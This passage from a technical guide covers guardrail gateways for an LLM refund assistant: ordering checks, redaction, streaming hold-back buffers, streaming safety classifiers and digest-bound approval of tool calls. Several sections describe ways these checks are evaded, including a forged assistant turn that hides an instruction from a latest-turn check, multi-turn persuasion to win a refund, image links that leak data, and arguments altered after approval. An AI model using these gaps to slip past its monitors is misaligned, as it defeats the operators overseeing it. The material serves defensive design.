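| Arrangement | Average wait | Wait if all checks allow | Average computing time |
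|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match, classifier, judge | 417 ms | 441 ms | 417 ms |
| Judge, classifier, pattern match | 438 ms | 441 ms | 438 ms |
| All three at once | 400 ms | 400 ms | 441 ms |
| Pattern match, then the other two at once | 397 ms | 401 ms | 437 ms |

The last arrangement is a good default. It adds a millisecond for honest customers, and during a flood of requests the pattern match still reduces the load on the slower checks. Running all three checks at once takes about 378 ms on average if the pipeline stops waiting as soon as one denies, but the extra time saved is again only on requests that it refuses.

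NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running independent checks in parallel if they spend most of their time waiting for another service. Checks that keep the local processor busy may gain nothing from this, because they compete for the processor.

Faster checks can also be less accurate. Uber's classifier has to return a result before the agent may start, and the company wants 90% of calls to finish within 100 ms. One candidate model approved 7% of a set of generic attack prompts, but its median time of 150 ms ruled it out. Uber instead deployed a model that took 95 ms, approved 15% of the same prompts and blocked slightly fewer legitimate requests. After further work on the servers, the median fell to between 19 and 25 ms in load tests, excluding network time.

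### A pipeline with measured costs

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway for tool calls built into the kernel of an experimental operating system and reports measurements for each layer. The gateway's checks belong at step 7 of the refund turn, but the same questions about order apply to them. A microsecond (µs) is a thousandth of a millisecond.

| Layer | What it checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
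| 1. Schema | Whether the call has the right form | 0.10 µs |
| 2. Trust tier | Whether this agent may use this tool | 1.15 µs |
| 3. Rate limit | Whether the agent is calling too often | 0.02 µs |
| 4. Pre-filter | Known attack patterns in the arguments | 7.50 µs |
| 5. Semantic gate | Whether a language model finds the call dangerous | 358 ms |
| 6. Policy | Twelve fixed rules | 1.83 µs |

Including 0.73 µs for the audit entry, everything except the model takes about 11.3 µs. A denial at any layer stops the call, so a call that breaks the rate limit never reaches the model. This also protects other agents, because the model handles one call at a time, about 2.8 per second, and the rest have to queue.

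By the *c*/*r* rule, layer 6 should run before the model. Its *c* is so small that this order would be better even if layer 6 rejected only one call for every 195,000 that the model rejects. In the published algorithm, the policy check receives only the call and the agent's identity, so it doesn't need the model's answer.

The layers that take little compute can't replace the model. In a test of 37 dangerous and 64 harmless calls, the full pipeline stopped 30 of the dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of the harmless ones. Without the semantic gate, it stopped only 10 dangerous calls. Removing only the pre-filter raised the number of dangerous calls stopped from 30 to 31, so on this test the filter saved time without improving detection. Son wrote and labelled the test calls himself, and other people's calls might give different results.

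The 358 ms figure was also measured with the model running on an ordinary operating system. Inside Son's own system, which feeds the prompt to the model one token at a time, a check averaged 2.6 seconds on a different set of prompts.

If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every call. Son describes an audit entry for every decision, but the algorithm logs every denial except this one.

### When the order isn't a choice

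The *c*/*r* rule assumes every check reads the same text. A redaction breaks that assumption because later checks read the changed text. An "allow" issued before the redaction applies to text the gateway will no longer send.

Redaction should usually come early because many checks send the text to an outside service, which can leak a card number before the prompt reaches the model provider. The refund assistant's gateway should mask card numbers locally before calling an outside judge. But masking can also remove evidence. A fraud check that looks for one card number across several accounts needs the original number, so it has to run before the masking and inside the company's own systems.

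Redaction is less reliable when checks run in parallel. Suppose one check masks card numbers, another masks email addresses, and each returns a complete copy of the message. If the gateway keeps only the copy that arrives last, the other check's masking is lost. NVIDIA warns of such race conditions and recommends sequential mode for checks that change the input. Alternatively, each check can return only the positions to mask, and the gateway can apply all the masks itself.

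The order of checks also affects whether stored copies are redacted. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) is a design record for nr-llm, an extension that connects the website software TYPO3 to language models. The first design made the guardrail the outermost layer of the pipeline, so a reply from the provider reached it only after another layer had stored a copy, which was kept for 24 hours. If the model repeated a password, the caller received a redacted reply while the original stayed in the store. A day after the date of the original decision, Netresearch moved the guardrail inside the storage layers. nr-llm's guardrail screens only replies, but a log or cache that stores prompts before redaction also retains any secrets in them.

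### Checking while the model is already working

TrueFoundry and LiteLLM can start the model before the input checks have finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this by default. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs alongside the model and its tool calls unless the developer sets `runInParallel` to false.

Running the checks alongside the model can save more time than any reordering of the checks. If the checks take 401 ms and the model needs 600 ms to produce its first words, the customer waits about a second when the checks run first and 600 ms when they run alongside.

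When a parallel check denies a request, however, the provider already has the prompt, including any card number, and the company may have to pay for tokens it will never use. OpenAI warns that the agent may also have run tools by then. If the model requests the refund after 900 ms and an input check takes 1,500 ms, the $40 is paid out before the check returns "deny".

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking mode when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel mode when speed matters more than wasted work. The SDK's setting applies to the whole input check, but a pipeline can treat each commitment separately. It can finish the card-number check before starting the model, run the slower checks alongside the model, and hold back all text and tool calls until those checks finish. At the invented rejection rates, this wastes model calls on at most 13% of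 requests.

An agent's input guardrails also run only if that agent is the first in the workflow. If a reception agent hands a customer to a refund agent, the refund agent's input guardrails don't run. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, where a separate check can examine the arguments.

### How verdicts combine

When several checks return different verdicts, the pipeline needs a rule for combining them. In AISIX, a block from any guardrail stops the request. That is enough if the only other answer is "allow", but nr-llm has five verdicts:

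- **Allow** passes the reply to the next guardrail.
- **Redact** changes the reply and continues, so a later guardrail can still deny it.
- **Retry** asks the provider for a new reply, at most once, and screens that one too.
- **Require approval** stops the process with an error that the application can send to a human reviewer.
- **Deny** stops the process with a different error.

Under the original design, a retry could return the stored copy of the reply that the guardrail had just rejected. Moving the guardrail inside the storage layers fixed this too. A retry verdict has no obvious use for prompts, because the provider hasn't answered yet and the customer's message will be the same if the gateway reads it again.

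"Require approval" and "deny" both stop the process immediately, so the result depends on the order of the checks. Suppose a check requires approval for a message that a later check would deny. A reviewer then spends time on a message that would be denied anyway. If the reviewer approves it and the remaining checks don't then run, the message reaches the model.

A pipeline can avoid this by collecting all the verdicts and applying the strictest. For a prompt, the verdicts from strictest to least strict are deny, require approval, redact and allow. The order of the checks then no longer affects the decision, provided that they all read the same text. The drawback is that every check has to run.

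DefenseClaw combines results differently. Its pattern matcher and its model judge produce findings, which the pipeline merges, and a separate policy stage turns the merged findings into one action with a reason. Cisco gives the judge 1,500 ms and every other stage 10 ms or less. Exceeding a budget doesn't fail the pipeline but records a "slow event". The documentation also lists five invariants, properties that should hold for every inspection:

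1. Every input produces exactly one verdict, even after an error. A setting determines whether an error becomes "allow" or "block".
2. The same content, direction, strategy and rule version always produce the same verdict, except where the model judge answers inconsistently.
3. No decision depends on the time of day.
4. The pipeline never stores request bodies permanently, only hashes (short codes computed from the content) and fingerprints, which it can redact.
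5. No stage can change the policy.

Under the first invariant, the calling program always gets an answer it can act on, but an error that becomes a "block" still needs a label to distinguish it from a denial.

The second invariant allows DefenseClaw to store and reuse verdicts, which can save the judge's 1,500 ms on a repeated message. The lookup comes after normalization, so it uses the same text as the checks. The list of things that determine a verdict doesn't include the caller, which works for a rule about violent content. But a rule about who may see order 1182 would need the caller's identity in the stored key, or one customer's "allow" could be reused for another.

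### How much of the conversation to scan

The application sends the whole conversation with every request, and AISIX offers two settings for how much of it the input checks read again. The default, `all`, covers every message, while `latest_turn` covers only what comes after the last assistant message and leaves out system messages, which contain the developer's instructions.

Rescanning the whole history on every turn takes a lot of processing in long conversations. If each turn adds 200 tokens, a 20-turn conversation contains 4,000 tokens, but the check processes 42,000 in total. The history may also exceed the size limit, and the gateway then refuses the customer's request because the conversation is too long.

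Checking the whole message history can also lock a customer out. Once a message matches a rule, every later request contains that message and fails, however harmless the new message is. API7 gives this as the reason for `latest_turn`, which checks only the current turn. That setting doesn't help if the model never answered the blocked message, because the message still counts as part of the current turn, so the application has to remove it from the history.

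However, `latest_turn` can undo redaction. Suppose a customer includes her card number in her first message. The gateway masks the number in the request it forwards, but the application's history keeps the original. The application sends that history with the second request. The check skips the earlier message, so the provider receives the card number. API7 recommends keeping `all` for guardrails that mask personal data.

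The narrow setting also assumes that a check examined each old message when it was new. This is false if the check was down and failed open, if an operator has added a rule since, or if the caller invented the history. Where the caller's own software assembles the conversation, as many coding tools do, an attacker can write a harmful instruction, add a fake assistant reply after it and finish with "thanks, please continue". Only the last message falls within the window. In the refund chat, the company's application writes the history, so a customer can't do this through the normal interface.

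Some attacks can also be recognized only across several messages, because each message may look acceptable alone. A customer might first persuade the assistant that she is a supervisor, later persuade it that supervisors can approve refunds without a return, and finally ask for the $40. Pal and colleagues' guardrail checks one turn at a time, and they leave checks on whole conversations to future work.

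A pattern match for card numbers takes little compute, so it can run on the full history every time. A compute-intensive judge can read only the latest turn on ordinary requests and the whole conversation when the assistant is about to take a costly action, such as paying a refund. After a rule change or a check that failed open, the gateway should rescan the old messages before it goes back to checking only the latest turn.

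## Holding streamed text until it has been checked

In step 5 of the refund turn, after the prompt has passed its checks, the model starts to write its apology to the customer. Each piece of the stream commits when it reaches her, and she has read nearly all of the text by the time the gateway has the complete version.

Checking each piece separately can miss a violation that spans several pieces. A unit test on Docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for Rust code, feeds a scanner a 16-digit card number in two chunks of eight digits, neither of which looks like a card number.

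A violation can also appear late in a reply. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people who want to poach anyway. The text before "However" gives little reason to stop the reply.

### Five ways to handle a stream

Products differ in how much text they release before a check can stop it. The waiting times in this section assume a model that writes 200 characters (about 50 tokens) a second.

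TrueFoundry doesn't apply output guardrails to streamed replies. The guardrails need the complete text, so they run only if the request sets `stream` to false. A developer who turns on streaming to make the chat feel faster may not notice that this disables the output checks.

Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a gateway plugin that collects a streamed reply in chunks and sends them to Google's screening service. The plugin ends the stream if it detects unsafe content, but Kong warns that such content "may appear briefly before termination". Operators can shorten the wait by choosing a smaller buffer.

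Cisco's DefenseClaw holds only the beginning of a reply. In the mode that can block, it collects the first 1,024 bytes, runs its pattern rules on them and releases them. It then scans again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters, which takes 2.5 seconds. It doesn't run a model judge during the stream because Cisco considers that too slow. At the end, DefenseClaw inspects the complete reply, but the customer already has the text, so this inspection can only report a problem. By default, this final inspection also uses only pattern rules. However, DefenseClaw holds streamed tool calls until they pass inspection.

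Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two streaming modes for Azure OpenAI. The default mode buffers the reply and releases each chunk after filtering it. The other mode, Asynchronous Filter, releases every token immediately and runs the filters in the background. If the filters find a violation, the service stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees a violation signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words start to appear before the service stops the stream with a notice that covers 991 characters.

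Microsoft's older *Content filtering* page describes the asynchronous mode as a preview for approved customers. Any customer can now turn it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal tools and creative writing, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

AISIX uses hold-back whenever an output guardrail can block.

| Product | Check during the stream | What the customer may see before a block |
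|---|---|---|
| TrueFoundry | None | The whole reply, because nothing blocks it |
| Kong, Model Armor plugin | Model Armor, on buffered chunks | Some unsafe text, "briefly" |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Patterns, on the first 1,024 bytes and then every 500 characters or more | Roughly 500 characters if a pattern matches, or the whole reply if only the final inspection finds the problem |
| Azure OpenAI, Asynchronous Filter | Classifiers, running behind the text | About 1,000 characters |
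| AISIX, guardrail that can block | The guardrail, before release | None of the text that the guardrail can read and flags |

Some products hold the entire reply. F5's *Streaming support* describes a security gateway that collects the full stream, scans it and returns a single JSON document, even to a client that asked for a stream. The customer sees nothing until the scan is complete, so a 4,000-character reply involves a wait of at least 20 seconds.

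### How much text to hold back

A gateway doesn't always need the whole reply. If a check looks for a pattern with a maximum length, a short buffer is enough.

Suppose a forbidden pattern is at most *L* characters long. The gateway has scanned the *n* characters received so far and found no complete match. The text may still end with the beginning of a match, which can be at most *L* − 1 characters long because the match is incomplete. The gateway must therefore hold the last *L* − 1 characters and can release characters 1 to *n* − *L* + 1.

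A 16-digit card number with three spaces has 19 characters, so the gateway holds 18:

```
held = ""
for piece in stream:
    held = held + piece
    if check(held) != "allow":
        send_error()
        return
    release(held[:-18])
    held = held[-18:]
release(held)
```

The first chunk in the unit test is "Credit card: 45320151". The gateway releases "Cre" and holds the other 18 characters. When the second chunk arrives, the check finds the card number across both chunks and stops the stream before any digit is released. If the check crashes or the provider's connection breaks with an error, the program never reaches the last line, so the held text stays in the gateway.

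At 200 characters a second, holding 18 characters delays the whole reply by 0.09 seconds, plus the time the check needs. This delay doesn't accumulate as the reply streams. Holding 1,000 characters delays the text by 5 seconds.

A gateway still needs to hold text back when its checks reread earlier text. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) describes the streaming mode of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which by default checks chunks of 200 tokens together with the 50 tokens before them. The overlap lets a check detect a violation that crosses a chunk boundary, but by then the gateway has already released the earlier chunk. If that chunk ended after the fifteenth digit of a sixteen-digit card number, the customer already has fifteen digits when the next check finds the number. She can calculate the last digit because it is a checksum of the others.

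The rule depends on choosing the right *L*:

- *L* must include everything the pattern looks at. If a card number counts only when a non-digit follows it, *L* is 20.
- If the pattern allows any number of spaces between digits, it has no maximum length. The developer has to set a limit, and a number with more spaces than that will get through.
- A match at the end of the buffer may still grow. If a check masks a 16-digit number and three more digits follow, those three may reach the customer. The gateway should wait for the next character before it masks.

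The gateway can also hold only text that might be the start of a match. If it is checking for card numbers, a sentence without digits passes with no delay. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* similarly lets text through until a start marker appears, then holds everything up to a stop marker.

### Checks on meaning have no safe buffer size

Card numbers have a maximum length, but many other violations don't. Suppose the assistant tells a customer to enter the code 7731 at the checkout, and it looks like an ordinary voucher code. Several paragraphs later, the assistant adds that the code is reserved for staff. The gateway can block that later sentence, but by then the customer can already use the code.

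For any *L*, the harmful text in a reply and the text that shows it is harmful can be more than *L* characters apart, so only a check that reads the whole reply before release is certain to cover both. Sometimes the developer can turn a rule about meaning into a rule about patterns. For example, with a list of staff codes, a lookup would find 7731 as soon as it appeared.

Missing context can also make a check stop a harmless reply. If the assistant quotes a fraudulent email and then warns the customer to delete it, the first half may look like fraud. *FreoStream* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to train classifiers that cope better with unfinished text. It argues that streaming guards refuse too much harmless but sensitive content, and protect less well against attacks on the model, because they judge a reply before its later tokens exist.

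### Classifiers for unfinished text

Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers work badly when they reread a growing reply after every token. They trained classifiers of three sizes on complete replies, then tested them on both complete and partial ones. They also trained a "streaming content monitor" of each size, which learns from labels on individual tokens. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, averaged over harmful and harmless replies. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags).

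| Parameters | Ordinary classifier, complete reply | Ordinary classifier, partial reply | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

On partial text, the largest ordinary classifier wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless replies. The streaming monitors did about as well as classifiers that had read the whole reply, or better, and stopped harmful replies after 18% of the tokens on average. They caught about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. In a 4,000-character reply, 18% is 720 characters, which the customer has already seen unless the gateway was holding them.

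The test data came from the same collection of 29,000 prompts and replies as the training data, which probably made the task easier. The token labels are also crude, because a language model marked the harmful sentences and every noun, verb and adjective in them then counted as harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss nuances.

About 44% of the replies in the collection are harmful, far more than a shop's assistant should produce. The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless replies. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, it would stop about 21 harmless replies for every harmful one.

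Operators can require several harmful tokens before the monitor stops the stream. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising the number from one to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low number for children's services and a compromise between precision and recall for customer service. A higher number also lets more harmful words reach the screen, unless the gateway holds back enough text to cover them.

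Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese developer Qwen, has a version that checks complete replies and a streaming version that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To label the training data, the developers had several models continue each partial reply many times. They marked a token as the start of unsafe content if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also classified the text up to that point as unsafe. The second condition matters because a harmless opening can have mostly harmful continuations.

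The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares both versions on seven English test sets for replies. From smallest to largest, the streaming models averaged F1 scores of 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1, while the versions that read the whole reply averaged 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9. At the largest size, the streaming model scored lower by between 0.4 points, on reasoning traces, and 5.9 points, on SafeRLHF. The averages use whichever of two strictness settings did better on each set, so an operator using one setting throughout should expect somewhat lower scores. These scores aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' figures, which come from different data.

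To prevent false alarms, the streaming version flags a reply only after it scores two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. A gateway that releases each token as soon as the model scores it will therefore show the first of the two before the model flags the reply.

*SentGuard* (2026) judges a reply sentence by sentence. It reports how much of an unsafe reply the guard reads before it stops and how many tokens this saves on average. The last column below is a rough calculation from those two figures:

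| Test set | Share of reply read | Tokens saved | Tokens read, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.69% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.73% | 90 | 21 |
| XSTest | 7.15% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.67% | 451 | 22 |
| StreamSafe | 9.00% | 164 | 16 |

The percentages vary widely, mainly because the replies differ in length. The guard seems to stop after about 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence, on every set. Most unsafe replies in these sets are probably recognizable from the start, for instance because they agree to a harmful request. The results are therefore weak evidence about replies like the one on poaching, which starts well and turns harmful later.

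Another approach is to forecast whether the rest of a reply will be harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard called StreamGuard to do this. StreamGuard's F1 on streamed replies was 81.9, against 80.4 for the largest Qwen3Guard streaming model in its strict setting. A guard that forecasts can stop a reply before anything harmful appears, but it can also stop one that would have stayed harmless, and the operator then has no harmful text to justify the decision.

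Accuracy scores for streaming guards often don't measure how early a guard stops a harmful reply. In its comparison of guards, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point, so a guard that stops a harmful reply at the last word scores the same as one that stops it at the first. Before choosing a guard, an operator needs to know how many harmful characters reach the customer before the guard stops the reply.

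### The cost of checking every token

A guard that scores one token while the model writes the next adds no delay as long as it keeps up. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a checking time of 0.37 ms per token when one graphics processor checks 64 replies at once. That figure is the 23.7 ms each step takes, divided by 64. Each step checks one token of every reply, so the guard processes about 42 tokens a second for each reply. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the guard would be almost four seconds behind after 1,000 tokens, and a gateway that waits for its verdicts would pass that delay on to the customer. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that an optimization it didn't use would make the steps for a single reply substantially faster.

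Other guards reuse calculations the model has made. *Kelp* (2025) adds a 20-million-parameter component that reads the model's internal state, and in its own tests it beat Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most datasets. *PGuard* (2026) runs inside the software that serves the model. Both need access to the model itself, so a company that calls an outside provider can't install them in its gateway.

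*PGuard* can also send flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about it. In a gateway with hold-back, this could make false alarms less disruptive. When the fast guard flags something, the gateway would stop releasing text until the slower guard has checked it. Many of the 21 harmless replies in the earlier example would then pause for a second or two instead of ending in an error.

A simpler solution may be enough for the refund assistant. A 200-character apology takes one second to write, so the gateway can hold all of it and run a complete check with little delay. If the assistant also writes long explanations, the gateway can release those sentence by sentence and keep an 18-character buffer for card numbers.

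### How AISIX processes a stream

Before a gateway can check anything, it has to extract the text from the stream's events. API7's documentation describes how AISIX does this in unusual detail. On the routes that follow Anthropic's Messages format and OpenAI's Responses format, the process is roughly as follows:

1. If every output guardrail is in monitor mode, AISIX forwards the stream as it arrives and runs the checks afterwards. If at least one guardrail can block, it holds the stream.
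2. AISIX collects the events in a buffer. Depending on the type of guardrail, it checks the buffer in windows or waits for the complete reply.
3. If the buffer exceeds its limit, 262,144 bytes by default, AISIX blocks the reply.
4. AISIX parses each event. It can read an event whose data is a single JSON document or contains nothing to scan. If the data covers several lines, it joins them first.
5. AISIX removes any complete event that it can't read. The blocking check still searches the removed text, so a forbidden phrase there stops the whole reply.
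6. If the last event breaks off without its end marker, AISIX completes it when the content is readable. Otherwise it cuts the event without scanning it.
7. AISIX checks and masks the remaining events, then either releases them or drops them and reports an error.

AISIX removes unreadable events in step 5 because it can't reliably mask text in them. The customer may notice that part of the reply is missing. AISIX logs how many events and bytes it removed, so an operator can tell whether a reply is short because events were removed.

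The limit in step 3 is generous for plain text. At 200 characters a second, a model would take about 22 minutes to write 262,144 characters. But each event wraps only a few characters in its own JSON, so the limit allows much less text if it counts that JSON. Operators with long replies should test how much text fits.

For some AISIX guardrails, the operator can set the overflow rule to `fail_open`. When the buffer overflows, AISIX then releases the buffered text unchecked and unmasked, skips the final scan and doesn't record a bypass. If 8,192 bytes arrive before the stop marker, Drupal's filter instead evaluates what it has collected and starts again with an empty buffer.

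Even with hold-back, the AISIX gateway forwards an event without scanning its text if the event is valid JSON but of a type the gateway doesn't recognize. API7 explains that rejecting such events would break replies that work today. But if a provider introduces a new event type that contains text, that text bypasses the guardrail until API7 adds support for the type.

On the route for OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, AISIX builds every outgoing event from one it has decoded, so content it cannot decode never reaches the customer, even when harmless. If a provider ignores the request for a stream and returns an ordinary JSON document, AISIX finds no events in it, and the customer may get an empty reply.

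AISIX also doesn't scan reasoning, the text in which some models work through a problem before they answer. This is true of every route, streamed or not, except for some traffic in formats that AISIX doesn't recognize. Earlier versions did scan reasoning on some routes, so a rule that used to block a reply because of a term in the reasoning may no longer block it. If the refund assistant displays its reasoning, the customer could read another person's address there even though a guardrail covers the answer. The simplest fix is to hide the reasoning, but suitable checks do exist. Qwen3Guard's streaming models scored between 81.6 and 85.4 on a test set that included reasoning traces.

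### Errors after the stream has begun

When a gateway refuses an unstreamed reply, it can return an error code instead of the text. A web response begins with its status code, so once a stream has started with 200 (success), the gateway can't change the code and has to report the error inside the stream.

When AISIX refuses a held stream, it formats the error to match the route. On Chat Completions, the last event is an error with the code `content_filter`. On the Anthropic route, the error has the type `invalid_request_error` and no code, so an application has to read the error message to tell whether the reply broke a rule or AISIX couldn't scan it. For some providers on the Responses route, AISIX returns an ordinary 422 error.

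Other products signal a block without sending an error event. DefenseClaw sends its block notice as a normal piece of the reply, followed by the usual end marker, so an application that looks only for errors may treat the blocked reply as complete. Azure ends the stream with the finish reason "content_filter".

An application can handle these differences with the same approach as the fail-closed refund code. It treats the reply as incomplete unless it receives a normal finish reason and sees no sign of a block or a failed check. A block that looks like an ordinary ending would pass this test, so developers should trigger a block on purpose to see what their gateway sends.

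### What to do with text the customer has seen

After the gateway has released text, the application still controls what is displayed and what is saved in the conversation. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications using Asynchronous Filter act on its late signals, for example by redacting the displayed text. The stream includes a `check_offset`, the position up to which the filters have finished. An application could show text beyond that position in grey and save only the text before it. The offset includes the prompt's length, so the application has to subtract that length to find the position in the reply.

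A customer may remember text after the application removes it from the screen. She may also have copied it, or a screen reader may have read it aloud. If the text promised a refund, deleting it silently could make things worse, because she may already be counting on the money. The application should tell her that it has withdrawn the message and give her the correct information.

The application also has to remove the blocked text from the conversation history. Otherwise it sends the text back to the model with the next request, where the model may continue from it, and an input check that reads the whole history may block every later message. Replacing the text with a short note that the application withdrew the previous reply keeps the conversation intelligible.

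Links and images in a streamed reply need more care than words. The browser may request an image as soon as its address is complete. An attacker who has manipulated the model can put the customer's data in that address and receive it when the browser makes the request. Because the request is itself a commit point, the application shouldn't load images or make links clickable until the text has passed its check.

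If the application retries after a timeout or a broken connection, it should replace the partial reply instead of adding another below it. An automatic retry after a violation may produce the same text, and the company pays again. Azure charges for the prompt and for all tokens generated before the filter stopped the stream.

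## Tying approval to the tool call that is executed

After the apology, a tool call arrives in the same stream, and two steps later the refund tool issues the payment. In between, the gateway has to check the call, possibly get a person's approval, and then execute the same call that passed. It is easy to execute a different call by mistake, because several programs may handle the call and the person approving it may take hours to answer.

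### From fragments to a complete call

The gateway waits for the event that closes the tool call, then joins the fragments and parses them once. If the stream ends before that event, the gateway discards the fragments. Some JSON parsers repair unfinished input by adding the missing brackets. This is useful for displaying a stream but dangerous here, because an amount of $400 cut off after the second digit can become a complete call for $40.

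The gateway then validates the call against the tool's schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts and their form. A refund schema might require an order number, a positive whole number of cents and a known currency, and forbid any other field. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the gateway should reject it rather than try to correct it.

Next, the gateway normalises the arguments so that equal calls look equal. The amounts 40, 40.0 and "40.00" all become 4000 cents, and the fields go into a fixed order. The customer's identity comes from her login, not from the model. The result is a single object:

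```
issue_refund
{"amount_cents": 4000, "currency": "USD", "order": 1182}
```

All later steps use this object and never return to the model's original text.

### Checking the refund against the shop's rules

A tool may execute a well-formed call that breaks the business's rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies this problem in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The benchmark's tools will cancel a non-refundable booking if the call is well-formed, even though the written policy forbids it. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error.

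Reddy and colleagues added four "gates", short functions that read the database before a write and either allow or reject the call. The gates don't use a language model. The table shows the share of runs that ended with the correct database:

| Model and test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 750 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

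The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence, because nobody has repeated it and its confidence interval, from 0.4 to 20.8 points, almost includes zero. Reddy and colleagues also tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them.

Most of the improvement came from the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its rejections were correct. In one task where the customer lies to get a cancellation, runs with the gates succeeded 16 times out of 16, and runs without them succeeded at most once, because this gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says. But a gate for baggage rules was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, so operators need to measure each gate separately.

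The gates didn't help in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules. A company that controls its refund tool should therefore put the rules there. A company that can't change the tool can put them in the gateway. The gates in this study fail open, which avoids needless refusals in a benchmark, but a refund gate should fail closed.

General-purpose checks are also fast enough to run before every call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a firewall that scans a call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the operator's policies and returns "allow", "block" or "pending" (a person has to decide). Aegis added a median of 8.3 ms per call, and no more than 23.1 ms for 99% of calls, whereas a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

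Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set and wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If such errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 harmless calls has about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The attack result doesn't show that Aegis would block every real attack. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a check that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking them all.

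### The gap between check and use

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this flaw in agents, where other programs can change the data between one tool call and the next. It tests three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state and fusing tools. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining the three reduced the rate of flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

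After a reviewer approves a $40 refund, the amount in the tool call may change to $400, or a colleague may refund the order separately. The gateway can detect the changed amount by comparing the call with the approved one, but it has to check the order again to detect the separate refund.

Several agent frameworks don't make the first comparison reliably. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether their approval features bind an approval to the action that follows. Of the eight cases it could measure, three passed, one passed partially and four failed. Pydantic AI, for example, executes the arguments in a message history that the calling program supplies, so editing that history after the approval can change the amount. In CrewAI, one piece of code can alter the arguments after another has approved them. By contrast, OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each call's ID to one fixed set of arguments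 and refuses to resume a run if the arguments differ. The tests cover the frameworks' documented features, and developers can add their own comparison.

### Binding the approval to a digest

The gateway can compare the two calls with a digest, another name for the hashes that DefenseClaw stores in place of request bodies. If a single character of the text changes, a function such as SHA-256 gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The procedure is as follows:

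1. The gateway shows the reviewer the order, the customer and the amount, all taken from the normalised call.
2. When the reviewer approves, the gateway sets an expiry time. It makes a list of the tool name, the normalised arguments, the caller, the policy version and the expiry time, and computes the list's digest.
3. It stores the digest, the expiry time and a count of one remaining use where neither the model nor the application can change them.
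4. Just before execution, it builds the list again from the call it is about to send, the current caller, the current policy version and the stored expiry time. It then computes a second digest.
5. It goes ahead only if the digests match, the approval hasn't expired and a use remains. It removes that use and then sends the call.

Suppose a faulty program changes the amount to $400 after the approval. The gateway now compares digests of these two texts:

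```
approved:
["issue_refund", {"amount_cents": 4000, "currency": "USD",
 "order": 1182}, "customer-77", "policy-12", "14:30"]

about to execute:
["issue_refund", {"amount_cents": 40000, "currency": "USD",
 "order": 1182}, "customer-77", "policy-12", "14:30"]
```

The extra zero changes the digest, so the gateway stops the refund and asks for a new approval. If the shop publishes new refund rules at 14:10, the policy version changes and the old approval no longer works. Another customer's session can't use the approval because the caller's identity wouldn't match.

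The digest covers only what the gateway puts into the list. If the refund tool also accepts an optional destination account and normalisation drops that field, somebody could redirect the money without changing the digest. The gateway must therefore hash the same object that it sends to the tool.

A plain digest is also computed without a secret key, so a program that can write to the approval store can replace the old digest with one that matches the new call. If the approval has to pass through the application, the gateway should sign it.

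The reviewer's screen matters as much as the digest. If it shows the model's own summary, "a $40 refund for a damaged parcel", while the call contains $400, the reviewer approves the wrong amount and the two digests still match.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate, which ties each approval to a session, an expiry time, a number of uses, and a digest of the tool and its exact arguments. The gate accepts approvals only as events from the host program, so a document that claims "the manager has approved this" has no effect. Microsoft made a related decision for its agent governance toolkit in September 2026. The design record, cited in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), is titled "Use an action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol".

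### One approval, one refund

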